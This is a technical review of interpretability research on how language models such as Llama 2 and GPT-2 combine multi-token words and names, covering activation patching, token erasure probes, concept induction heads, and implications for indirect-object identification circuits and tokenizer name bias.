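Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out which components do the work. They started with 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 and split them artificially, so that they could compare each split word with the intact one. Their measure, canonicity, is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

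canonicity = cos(vector at the last piece, vector at the intact word)

Both vectors come from the residual stream after layer 30, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B. The computation has largely settled by then, but the final layer changes the vector again to predict the next token.

Canonicity also predicts behaviour. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Where a word is split can matter a great deal. Llama 2 continues "ad + vanced" much as it continues "advanced", with words such as "technology", but after "advance + d" its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet".

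Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of split words that share one token. One word in each pair has high canonicity (the successful split) and the other has low canonicity (the failed split), with a difference of at least 0.30. They patched one activation at a time from the successful run into the failed run. The patching score is the percentage of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes, measured by similarity to the successful word.

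| Example pair (successful, failed) | Shared token | Gap closed by layer-1 attention | Largest effect of one MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| po + or, err + or | Last | 53% | 28% (layer 2) |
| fo + lder, fo + od | First | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |

In the first pair, both runs have the same token at the last position, so any difference there must come from the earlier token. Attention in layer 1, the second of 32 layers, carries most of that information. Patching before this layer has no effect, and later attention layers add little. As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed only 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure.

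Three of the layer's attention heads account for most of the effect. Patching all three together closes 39% of the gap, more than the sum of their separate effects. Their output aligns weakly but consistently with the whole word's embedding, with a cosine similarity of only 0.053, so it isn't the finished word.

When the first token is the same in both runs, attention transmits nearly the same vector, and patching that vector changes almost nothing. The difference between "folder" and "food" appears in the MLP instead. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first token and the MLP combines that signal with the second token.

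The 53% for the MLP is weaker evidence for the second half of that conclusion than it seems, because the patched output also includes whatever the MLP computes from lder alone. Removing the MLP output in layer 0, before the first piece has had any measurable influence, does about as much damage as removing it in layer 1. The 28% in the other type of pair is more informative, because the MLP outputs in those pairs can differ only as a result of what attention has brought in.

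The patches changed the model's predictions as well as its internal vectors. With layer-1 attention patched, the model's top next-token prediction matched the one it made for the intact word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. Patching in an attention vector from an unrelated word raised the match rate only to 3.9%. The rate for successful splits was 60.4%.

Words with more tokens need more layers, but the increase is uneven. For two-token words, the residual stream at the last token contains enough information after layer 2 to close 80% of the gap. Three-token words reach that point at layer 5 and six-token words at layer 6. These figures are for pairs of words that differ only in their first token, such as "anticipation" and "participation" (four tokens each).

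The tokens between a word's first and last tokens act as relays. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted one middle position at a time, canonicity fell only within a window of two or three layers. The window moved about one layer deeper with each position, as it would if information about the first token travelled along the word. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In the longer words, this drop was larger than the sum of the separate effects, so one relay can partly make up for the loss of another.

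### Stored words or continuous composition

Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP looks up a stored word. When they multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal strength, and then declined. They argue that a discrete lookup would have produced a threshold or a step.

This doesn't settle the question, because canonicity would also rise smoothly if the MLP retrieved a fixed vector for each word. Adding half of that vector to the residual stream would still move the total part of the way towards the word. A better test would vary the MLP's input, for example by gradually strengthening the signal from attention, and check whether its output changes suddenly.

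The two accounts are also more alike than the word "lookup" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are each shared by many token sequences, which also fits this description.

The studies differ more clearly on which layers assemble the word. Busigin and Pinter find that removing any one MLP output after layer 3 hardly affects canonicity, whereas Kaplan and colleagues see the MLPs' role begin around layers 3 and 4. But Kaplan and colleagues removed all the matching outputs together and measured similarity to the input embedding. One possible explanation is that the first few layers identify the word, and later MLPs add a representation that resembles its embedding.

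Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested a simpler rule, that a word's vector is the sum of its pieces' vectors. They used 3,432 words that six models from five families all have as single tokens and can also build from two tokens. They ran the two pieces separately, added the vectors, and learned one linear map from the sums to the whole words' vectors. Then they checked on unseen words whether each mapped sum was closest to the right word's vector.

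The rule worked well in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse at most depths. In Qwen2.5 and Falcon it worked until the later layers. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it worked moderately well for the input embeddings but failed almost immediately after them. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama may depend more on memorized combinations.

The tokenizer could explain some of this difference. Every model received the same whole words, but the two pieces could differ because they had to come from each model's own vocabulary. Models also don't normally process the pieces of a word separately. When Peng and colleagues ran the two pieces together, the rule worked better in every model, and the middle layers of the Llama models fitted it well. The families therefore look more alike when the models receive a split word in the usual way.

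### Why the number of layers differs between models

Busigin and Pinter repeated their tests on twelve models and found the same two steps in all twelve. The number of layers varied with the position encoding, which is how a model represents token order. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Llama, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-J use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

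The last three columns of the table give the first layer, counting from 0, at which the last piece contains enough to close 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Tokenizer | Layers in model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | GPT-2 | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | Llama 2 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | Gemma 2 | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
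| Pythia 410M, 1B, 6.9B | Rotary | GPT-NeoX | 24, 16, 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | BLOOM | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | GPT-2 | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | GPT-2 | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | GPT-2 | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | GPT-2 | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | GPT-2 | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the difference as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. Their suggested explanation, which they have not tested, is that a rotary head can find the previous token in a single step, while a model with learned positions first has to compute from two absolute positions that the tokens are adjacent.

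The tokenizer is a possible confound here too. All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer, but GPT-J is the only rotary model that does, so the evidence against the tokenizer as the cause comes largely from GPT-J. GPT-J has the same tokenizer and training text as GPT-Neo-1.3B, yet it reaches the 80% mark at layer 1, while GPT-Neo reaches it at layer 5. Patching the residual stream after layer 1 closes 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J and 4.0% in GPT-Neo.

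GPT-J is also several times larger than GPT-Neo, but size is an unlikely explanation. OPT-6.7B is larger still and needs ten layers, while Pythia-410M is the smallest of the twelve and needs three. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Busigin and Pinter accepted pairs with a canonicity difference of only 0.05 in GPT-Neo, against 0.15 in GPT-J, but it is hard to attribute a gap of nearly 79 percentage points to that. Position encoding is the best available explanation, though one model is limited evidence for ruling out the tokenizer.

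A GPT-2 layer profile can therefore shift in a Llama replication for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer. Suppose that heads which recognize a repeated two-token name appear around layer 9 in GPT-2 XL and layer 4 in Llama-2-7B. Both models may use the same mechanism, with Llama assembling the name in an earlier layer. Dividing layer numbers by the total number of layers doesn't remove the difference, since layer 7 of 48 is still proportionally deeper than layer 2 of 32.

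The tokenizer affects how many tokens a name has, and the effect of an extra token depends on the model. Going from two tokens to three moves the 80% mark by three layers in Llama-2-7B and by seven in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 small isn't among the twelve models, but it has only 12 layers, so it can't reach that mark at the same layer as GPT-2 XL for three-token words.

Names that are single tokens in both models avoid detokenization, but the circuits that process them could still shift. If Busigin and Pinter's explanation is right, it should apply to any head that has to attend to the previous token, including the previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit.

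### Artificial splits and natural names

Busigin and Pinter's results come only from forced splits. Rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits have no single-token version to compare with, so the study leaves them out.

The two kinds of split may well behave differently. Llama 2's tokenizer doesn't normally produce po + or for "poor", so the model had little training in combining those pieces. It receives Monk as Mon + k whenever the name appears mid-sentence, which could make natural names easier to assemble. But many of these names are rare, and the model may never have learned a good representation for them. The patching results also come from pairs chosen for a large difference in canonicity, so they are better evidence about unusually good and bad splits than about typical ones.

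Kaplan and colleagues tested words that the tokenizer splits naturally. Their 64% recovery rate shows that Llama 2 often assembles such words, but not that the same attention heads and MLPs are responsible.

Busigin and Pinter fitted a single direction in the layer-2 residual stream that predicts whether a split will have high or low canonicity. Given one split from the top fifth and one from the bottom fifth, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words, and a version fitted to words in Wikipedia sentences reaches 97%. In principle, a researcher could fit the direction on artificial splits and apply it to the names in a circuit experiment. The researcher would first need to check it against a test that doesn't require an intact token, such as whether the model can repeat the name from its last vector.

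## Token erasure in Llama models

Busigin and Pinter had to split words artificially, but Feucht and colleagues studied names and words that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B already receive as several tokens. They found that by about layer 10 of 32, the tokens of a name or word, such as "Star" in "Star Wars", are much harder to read from the vector at its last token. They had expected that vector to contain a record of the earlier tokens. They call this effect token erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the tokens while it forms a representation of the whole name.

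### Reading nearby tokens from one vector

Feucht and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each of five offsets, from −3 (three tokens back) through 0 (the current token) to +1 (the next token). Each probe is a single matrix that turns one residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In "We met Monk", which ends in the tokens Mon and k, the probe for offset −1 at the last position should give Mon, and the probe for offset 0 should give k. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

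The main test used CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7B and 5,495 for Llama-3-8B, so the results apply to subjects the models had learned something about. Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of the subject, but not at the other tokens in the prompts.

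They found the same pattern in 500 Wikipedia articles, both at the last tokens of multi-token words and at the last tokens of named entities such as people and places. They identified words by splitting the text at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached, so a one-token word followed by a comma may have counted as a multi-token word.

On ordinary Pile text, the current and previous tokens also become harder to read in deeper layers, but the decline is gradual. The first and middle tokens of a subject show a smaller drop than the last token.

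At single-token subjects, unlike multi-token ones, the probe for offset −1 recovered the previous token almost 100% of the time. That token is a separate word, whereas in a two-token name the token before the last is the first part of the name. The difference fits the idea that the model overwrites only the tokens it is combining. It also means that the same name can show erasure under one tokenizer and not under another.

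Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that, in Llama 2, a shortage of names in the probes' training data caused the probes to fail at last tokens. The first and middle tokens of the same names didn't show a comparable drop, and the test sequences were about equally rare in the training data whether or not they were subjects. In both groups, the median sequence never appeared in that data.

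### The erasure score

If erasure marks the sequences that a model treats as units, it should be possible to find those units by searching for it. Feucht and colleagues defined a score for any run of tokens from position p to position q. With n as the number of tokens in the run, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ w(t, i) × δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where the sum covers every position t in the run and the offsets i = −1 and i = −2. The parts are:

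- δ(t, i) is the probability that the probe at position t gives to the correct token at offset i in layer 1, minus the same probability in layer 9. It is positive when the token becomes harder to read.
- δ(q, 0) is this drop for the last token at its own position.
- w(t, i) is +1 if the token at offset i lies inside the run and −1 if it comes before the run. Erasure of tokens outside the run therefore lowers the score.
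- 1 + 2n is the number of drops in the calculation, so the score is an average.

The following example calculates the score of Monk in "We met Monk". All the probabilities are invented.

| Probe position | Correct token | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | k | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | + |
| k | Mon | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | + |
| k | met | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | − |
| Mon | met | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | − |
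| Mon | We | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | − |

The signed drops add up to 1.15, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.23. The token k on its own would score (0.70 − 0.70 − 0.10) / 3, or about −0.03, because Mon would then lie outside the run and its erasure would lower the score. The whole word therefore scores higher than its last piece.

Only two of the five drops for a two-token run can raise the score through erasure, and each is at most 1, so erasure alone can produce a score of at most 0.40. Yet Feucht and colleagues report 0.58 for "dramatic", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into "dram" and "atic". If they calculated the scores exactly by the formula, the tokens before "dramatic" must have become considerably easier to read between layers 1 and 9, and high scores reflect this change as well as erasure.

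### From scores to an implicit vocabulary

To divide a document into units, the segmentation algorithm scores every run of tokens, including single tokens and the whole document, and sorts the runs from highest to lowest score. It then goes down the list and accepts each run that doesn't overlap one it has already accepted. The accepted runs cover the whole document.

In a passage about Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring multi-token runs for Llama 2 were "dramatic", "twists" and "low bass". The algorithm also found "Monk", but with the apostrophe from "Monk's" attached (0.32). The algorithm can also split words. In sample output from Feucht and colleagues, "itions", the end of "compositions", is a separate segment with a score of −0.33. This happens when a run containing only the first part of a word scores higher than the complete word.

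Feucht and colleagues applied the algorithm to 500 documents at a time and collected every multi-token sequence that it accepted more than once. They regard the resulting list as part of the model's implicit vocabulary, the set of token sequences that the model treats as single units of meaning.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences found in Wikipedia text | 1,808 | 892 |
| Share that are multi-token words or entities | 44.9% | 5% |
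| Sequences found in Pile text | 1,658 | 819 |
| Share that are multi-token words or entities | 29.7% | 3% |
| Share of Wikipedia's multi-token words found | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The Llama 2 list for Wikipedia includes "North Dakota", "Mediterranean" and "Kuwait", but also fragments such as "enn State". The 44.9% appears to be the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for entities. A name like "Kuwait" is both a word and an entity, so the total may count some sequences twice.

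The last row of the table shows a more serious problem with the method. The list misses more than 98% of the multi-token words in the same text, partly because a sequence has to recur to be included. The result also depends heavily on the choice of layer 9. When Feucht and colleagues replaced it with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21, the share of words found in Llama 2 fell to 0.2% or 0.3%. The score can suggest candidate units, but readers can infer almost nothing from a name's absence from the list about how the model represents it.

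### Can vocabulary size explain the difference?

Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference between the two lists to Llama 3's vocabulary, which is four times as large as Llama 2's. Many common words that Llama 2 splits into several tokens are single tokens in Llama 3, so the remaining multi-token units should be longer. The Llama 3 list does contain phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", and the list from the Pile contains many pieces of code.

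This explanation is plausible for the kinds of sequence found, but a shortage of split words can't explain the low recall. Feucht and colleagues calculated recall against the words that each model's own tokenizer splits, and it was 16 times lower for Llama 3 than for Llama 2. Split words weren't scarce either, since the Wikipedia word test included 91,935 last tokens for Llama 3 and 80,606 for Llama 2.

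The measurement may have worked less well on Llama 3, where the probes had to choose among 128,256 tokens instead of 32,000. The 428,000 training tokens provided an average of about three examples per vocabulary entry, compared with 13 for Llama 2. Feucht and colleagues also used layer 9 for both models but report comparing it with other layers only for Llama 2. The Llama 3 probes did show erasure at the last tokens of names and words, but a score that combines many of their outputs could be noisier. The two models also differ in training data, so a cleaner test would use models that differ only in vocabulary size.

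### Whether the information is gone

A failed linear probe shows that the information can no longer be read linearly at that position. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent spelling, notes that the information could still be present in a nonlinear form or at another position.

For a familiar name, the last-token vector almost certainly retains some information about the name's tokens. Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2 to repeat whole words from their last-token vectors in layers 5 to 7. If a vector identifies the word Monk, it also determines the tokens, because the tokenizer always splits that word the same way in the same context. Recovering the token Mon from the vector then requires a lookup, which a single matrix may be unable to perform. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar method, Entity Lens, which reconstructs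 multi-token names from a model's representation of the entity.

More generally, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models map different inputs to different internal representations, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text. However, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the reconstruction uses the vectors from all positions together, so it doesn't show that anyone could recover Mon from the vector at k alone. Even if they could, an attention head might be unable to use the information.

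A linear probe is a reasonable guide to what a head can use, because a head also computes its queries, keys and values with linear maps. But the probe has to pick one token out of 32,000 or more, while a head may need only a rough match. Feucht and colleagues also trained their probes on all kinds of tokens. If the model stores token information in a different direction at the ends of names, a probe trained only on those positions might still find it.

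Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) provide some evidence in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* that last-token vectors retain information about a word's written form. They added together the value and output matrices of 80 heads in Llama-2-7B that copy tokens, and applied the resulting matrix to words' last-token vectors. On tasks that involve changes in spelling, arithmetic such as coding − code + dance = dancing worked better with the transformed vectors than with the originals. But they only checked which word on a fixed list was closest, and didn't separate words split into several tokens from those kept whole, so this is weak evidence about particular tokens such as Mon.

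### Evidence from other model families

Feucht and colleagues measured erasure in two Llama models of similar size. Busigin and Pinter covered more model families but didn't measure erasure.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in other model families. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, they trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Gemma 3. In all of these models, the probes identified the token easily in the first layers and did worst around the middle of the network. Their performance then partly recovered before declining near the output.

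Rizwan and colleagues averaged over all tokens and didn't examine the ends of words separately, so their study isn't a replication. But their results show why a study of erasure in Gemma or Qwen needs ordinary tokens as a baseline, since a drop at the end of a name could be part of the general decline.

The partial recovery suggests that, for ordinary tokens, at least some of the drop in probe accuracy comes from a change in how the vector encodes the token, not from erasure. Information moves only forward through the text, so if a position loses its token, no other position can restore it. Earlier context may help a probe guess the token, but any recovery beyond that must come from information that stayed in the vector while the probe was failing.

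### Copying tokens and copying words

If the last token of a name no longer clearly identifies the name's tokens, a model needs another way to copy the name. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two groups of attention heads that do this: token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy a whole word or name.

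To find the second group, they gave the model random tokens followed by a multi-token word such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), then repeated the random tokens and the first piece, w. In a corrupted version, the first half of the prompt contained unrelated tokens. They patched the output of one head at a time from the original run into the corrupted run, at the position just before the second w, and measured the probability of ax one step later. A head that copies single tokens should help predict w at the patched position, so a head that also makes ax more likely is probably transferring the whole word. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

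Token heads and concept heads overlap little and attend to different positions. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", where the model represents the whole word.

Without its concept heads, Llama-2-7B is worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but it can still copy text exactly. Without its token heads, it can no longer copy nonsense, but it can still translate. Either group of heads alone is enough to copy ordinary English words. With 32 token heads removed, the model tends to paraphrase a sentence it should repeat, writing "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines".

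Feucht, Todd and colleagues found similar results in Llama-3-8B but less clear results in the other two models they tested. Removing concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense in OLMo-2-7B, and removing token heads also impaired translation in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers have no firm explanation for the Pythia result, but they point out that Pythia was trained on much less text (0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others). The tokenizer is an unlikely cause of the OLMo result, since OLMo 2's vocabulary is closely related to Llama 3's.

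*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where removing 29 concept heads reduced accuracy in choosing a person's pronoun from 0.88 to 0.30. But common pronouns such as "he" and "she" are normally single tokens, so the result provides little evidence about names split into several tokens.

### What erasure changes in a circuit study

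When a name is split into several tokens, the token that a head matches or copies may not be at the last position. For example, Llama 2 splits Monk into Mon and k, so it has to produce Mon first when writing the name. A middle-layer head could attend to the position of Mon and copy that token, or it could attend to k and transfer a representation of the whole name, which later layers would have to convert into Mon. An experimenter who examines only one of these positions would miss heads that attend to the other.

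When a name is a single token, the two positions are the same, so both kinds of head attend to the same place. The original GPT-2 experiments used only such names, so attention patterns alone couldn't distinguish token copying from name copying. A replication with names split into several tokens might find two groups of heads where the original found one, even if the mechanism is the same. In Llama-2-7B, Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that the two groups are harder to separate on single-token words. Removing concept heads damaged translation less when the words were single tokens, which suggests that token heads can help translate those words.

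Heads in the first few layers, including those that match repeated tokens, work mostly before the drop and should be less affected than heads in the middle of the network. The drop may be smaller for unfamiliar names, since Feucht and colleagues tested CounterFact subjects only when the model answered correctly. They suggest that future work test the names of fictional towns and people who aren't famous.

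Researchers can check for erasure by running probes on the names in their own prompts and comparing the results at each name's last token with those at ordinary tokens in the same layer. Feucht and colleagues published their trained probes for the two Llama models. For GPT-2, Gemma or Qwen, researchers would have to train new probes, because each probe is specific to one model's vectors and vocabulary.

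## Indirect-object identification when names span several tokens

The indirect-object identification (IOI) circuit has to detect that one name occurs twice, keep the model from repeating it, and output the other name. When every name is a single token, all three steps use the same tokens. When a name has two tokens, a repeat can be detectable at the first token, but the name is complete only at the second, and the model still has to begin its answer with the first token of the correct name.

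No published experiment seems to trace the IOI circuit with multi-token names. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) includes "single-token names" in its description of the task. The walk-through below is therefore an inference from the published circuit, not a report of results.

### A two-token name in the circuit

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of Emilee, which a tokenizer may split into Emi and lee while keeping Emily whole. Suppose that the same tokenizer splits Emiko into Emi and ko. In the sentence "When Emiko and Emilee went to the store, Emilee gave a drink to", the right answer is Emiko, and the tokens are:

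When / Emi / ko / and / Emi / lee / went / to / the / store / , / Emi / lee / gave / a / drink / to

The third Emi, at position 12, has two earlier copies, in Emiko (position 2) and Emilee (position 5), so the duplicate-token heads may mark both names as repeats. They may also mark the Emi at position 5, although no name has been repeated by that point. The second lee has only one earlier copy, so its match is unambiguous. If the names shared their last token instead of their first, the first token would give the unambiguous match.

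The split also affects the circuit's position signal, if that signal is a relative pointer back to the subject's first mention. In this sentence, both correct matches are seven tokens back, and the false match with Emiko is ten tokens back. Even if the names shared no piece, the distance between the subject's two mentions would grow from six tokens to seven, because the second half of the first mention would lie between them.

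The induction route has the same ambiguity. When each name is a single token, the previous-token heads give "went" information about the subject. Here they give "went" information about "lee", and give both "ko" and the first "lee" information about "Emi". An induction head at the third "Emi" would match both "ko" and the first "lee", but one at the second "lee" would match only "went".

A head's depth affects whether it can use a whole multi-token name or only its pieces. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) lists GPT-2 small's previous-token heads in layers 2 to 4, induction heads in layers 5 and 6, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and name movers in layer 9. If GPT-2 small combines the pieces of two-token words nearly as late as GPT-2 Large did in Busigin and Pinter's tests (around layer 7), its induction heads have to match individual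 pieces, while its name movers may be able to use whole names.

The S-inhibition heads, which act at the END position, can attend to either piece of the second occurrence of "Emilee" or to both. If their attention is split, a researcher who checks only one position will underestimate their attention to the name. Which piece they attend to also matters, because a signal that identifies only "Emi" would suppress "Emiko" as well as "Emilee".

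The name mover heads could read the answer, Emiko, from its first token (position 2) or its last (position 3), but a head that literally copied the last token would output "ko" instead of "Emi". A head could also output the correct token by copying "Emi" from the first mention of Emilee, the wrong name.

After Emi, the model still has to choose between ko and lee. In the sentence, ko follows Emi once and lee follows it twice, so simple induction would favour the wrong name. The model would have to suppress the subject a second time, at a position that the GPT-2 circuit doesn't cover. Names that don't share a first piece avoid this problem, because each first piece has only one continuation in the prompt.

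### Evidence from other copying tasks

Feucht and colleagues found token and concept induction heads, which give some indication of which piece of a name the name movers would read. Concept heads, which attend to a word's last piece, are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers. Token heads, which attend to the next piece to be copied, are more scattered but more common in late layers. Name movers work late in GPT-2 small, so by analogy with token heads they might read the first piece.

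The analogy between induction heads and name movers is loose. The third-ranked token-copying head in Llama-2-7B also attends strongly to the last pieces of words, so one head can play both roles. Induction heads also find their target because the preceding text repeats, whereas a name mover must select one of two names without such a repetition.

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to IOI, in which a model reads a person's name and then answers a question with it. They used Qwen3-8B, with 50 names of one token, such as Einstein, and 50 of two tokens, such as Emily Dickinson. In one experiment, they blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to the name but still let the final position attend to it.

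Almost half the time, the model then named the right person but used the wrong tokens, such as "George" for Orwell or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for Tolkien. In two of the five templates, it also often gave another name or no name at all. When He and colleagues let the other words attend to the name again in just two early layers, exact copying improved substantially in both these templates.

A model can therefore select the right person without having the exact tokens available. An IOI experiment that measures the logit difference at END would record this as a failure to find the indirect object. The result also suggests that words near a name, such as "went" in the IOI sentence, may help the model reproduce the name's exact tokens. But the task differs from IOI because it has no repeated name to reject, and because a first name followed by a surname isn't the same as one word split into two tokens.

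A model can also detect a repeated name without rejecting it. *Detection Without Suppression* describes a stage in Pythia-160M's training when a linear probe at the subject's second mention recognized repeats with 99% accuracy, but the model's IOI accuracy was only 41%. At this stage, replacing that mention with an unrepeated name raised the logit difference by 0.94, so the repeat was making the model more likely to choose the wrong name. After IOI accuracy recovered, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.13.

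Probe accuracy was already about 89% at random initialization, so finding a duplicate signal at the token "Emi" or "lee" with a probe would be weak evidence that the circuit uses it. Patching each token separately would be a better test.

### Keeping only single-token names

Researchers usually avoid split names by keeping only those that are single tokens in every model they compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B when they built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They checked each name in the prompt "I am {name}", where it has a leading space, as it does mid-sentence.

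Their IOI dataset has 40,000 sentences, built from 43 templates and 166 first names. They divided it into four parts that share no names, with an average of about 40 names in each. The name list is valid only for the tokenizers they checked, so anyone who adds a Mistral model has to check the names again and may have to drop some.

The filter covers names but not the template's other slots. The place "car dealership" has at least two tokens, so the second mention of the subject can fall at different positions in two sentences from the same template. This doesn't affect patching between a prompt and its counterfactual, because the two differ only in their names. It would distort an average taken separately at each position, such as the one Wang and colleagues used to disable heads.

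### IOI accuracy with single-token names

Every name in the benchmark is a single token in all four models, so split names can't explain differences in accuracy. The models still differ considerably in greedy accuracy, the usual measure, which is the share of prompts where the model's most likely continuation is the right answer. Mueller and colleagues also report ranked-choice accuracy, the share of prompts where the right name is more probable than the other names offered as choices.

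| Model | Greedy accuracy | Ranked-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest greedy accuracy, but its score for ranking the indirect object above the subject rounds to 1.00, so it got that order wrong in at most 0.5% of sentences. In nearly all of the 31% of sentences that it got wrong on the greedy measure, its most likely next token must have been neither name. The scores don't show which token it was, but a word such as "the" or "his" would also continue "gave a drink to" naturally.

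The same explanation may apply to the accuracies of 71.7% and 73.4% that Haklay and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B on the original IOI dataset. Split names are unlikely to be the main cause. Llama 3's tokenizer may split some of that dataset's names, but Llama 3.1, which has the same tokenizer, does no better on names that are certain to be single tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and templates differ slightly.

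The measure also affects which sentences enter a circuit study. Haklay and colleagues used only sentences that the model answered correctly, which excluded more than a quarter of the sentences for Llama-3-8B. If this model behaves like Llama 3.1, it scored the right name higher than the wrong one in most of the excluded sentences. Selecting sentences by logit difference would keep those sentences and make the samples for GPT-2 and Llama more alike.

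### Which names the filter keeps

Keeping only single-token names excludes most first names. Nayeem and Rafiei tested 497,583 different first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. They found that 23,095 of the names (4.6%) are single tokens in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) are single tokens in all 12. The number of single-token names per tokenizer ranges from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya.

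The filter still leaves plenty of names for an IOI experiment, since the original study used only 100. The 4,052 names probably belong to far more than 0.8% of people, because common names are much more likely to be single tokens. The filter's main drawback is that the remaining names are unrepresentative.

Nayeem and Rafiei examined this in 7,469 of the more common names, grouped by the gender and ethnicity of the voters who have them. Of the names associated with men, 49.8% are single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of those associated with women. The share is 47.2% for names associated with non-Hispanic White voters, 46.4% for Asian and Pacific Islander voters, and 17.6% for non-Hispanic Black voters. When gender and ethnicity are combined, it ranges from 12.1% for names associated with Black women to 64.8% for those associated with White men.

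Differences in frequency and length explain only part of this. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token are 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black voters as for those associated with White voters. These figures are for names that are a single token in at least one tokenizer, which is a looser condition than a cross-family filter. But in each of the 12 tokenizers, men's names are more likely than women's to be single tokens, so a stricter filter is unlikely to remove that imbalance.

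Nayeem and Rafiei then looked for differences inside the models. They built 200 pairs of names, matched on frequency, length and demographic associations. In the Qwen, Llama and Ministral models they used, one name in each pair is always a single token and the other always has two or three. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

For each name, they gave the model a short scenario, such as a fellowship application, and read its probabilities for a set of adjectives at one intermediate layer. They weighted each adjective from −5 to 5 by how strongly it supported the judgement in question. In the fellowship task, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00 and "promising" 0.94. The gap is the difference between the weighted totals for the two names.

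Averaged over the three models, the single-token names scored higher in all four tasks, by 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for medical concern and 0.051 for lending. The fellowship gap corresponds to a shift of 2.7 percentage points of probability towards the supporting adjectives. The gaps differ widely between models. They range from 0.154 to 0.366 in Qwen and from 0.002 to 0.026 in Llama, and Ministral's gap for lending is negative.

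Nayeem and Rafiei caution that these results don't isolate the number of tokens as the cause, because they couldn't observe how often each name occurs in the training data. They matched names by frequency in Florida voter records, but a name that is common in Florida may be rare in text. The gaps can also change in later layers, and those for hiring and medical concern had reversed by the output.

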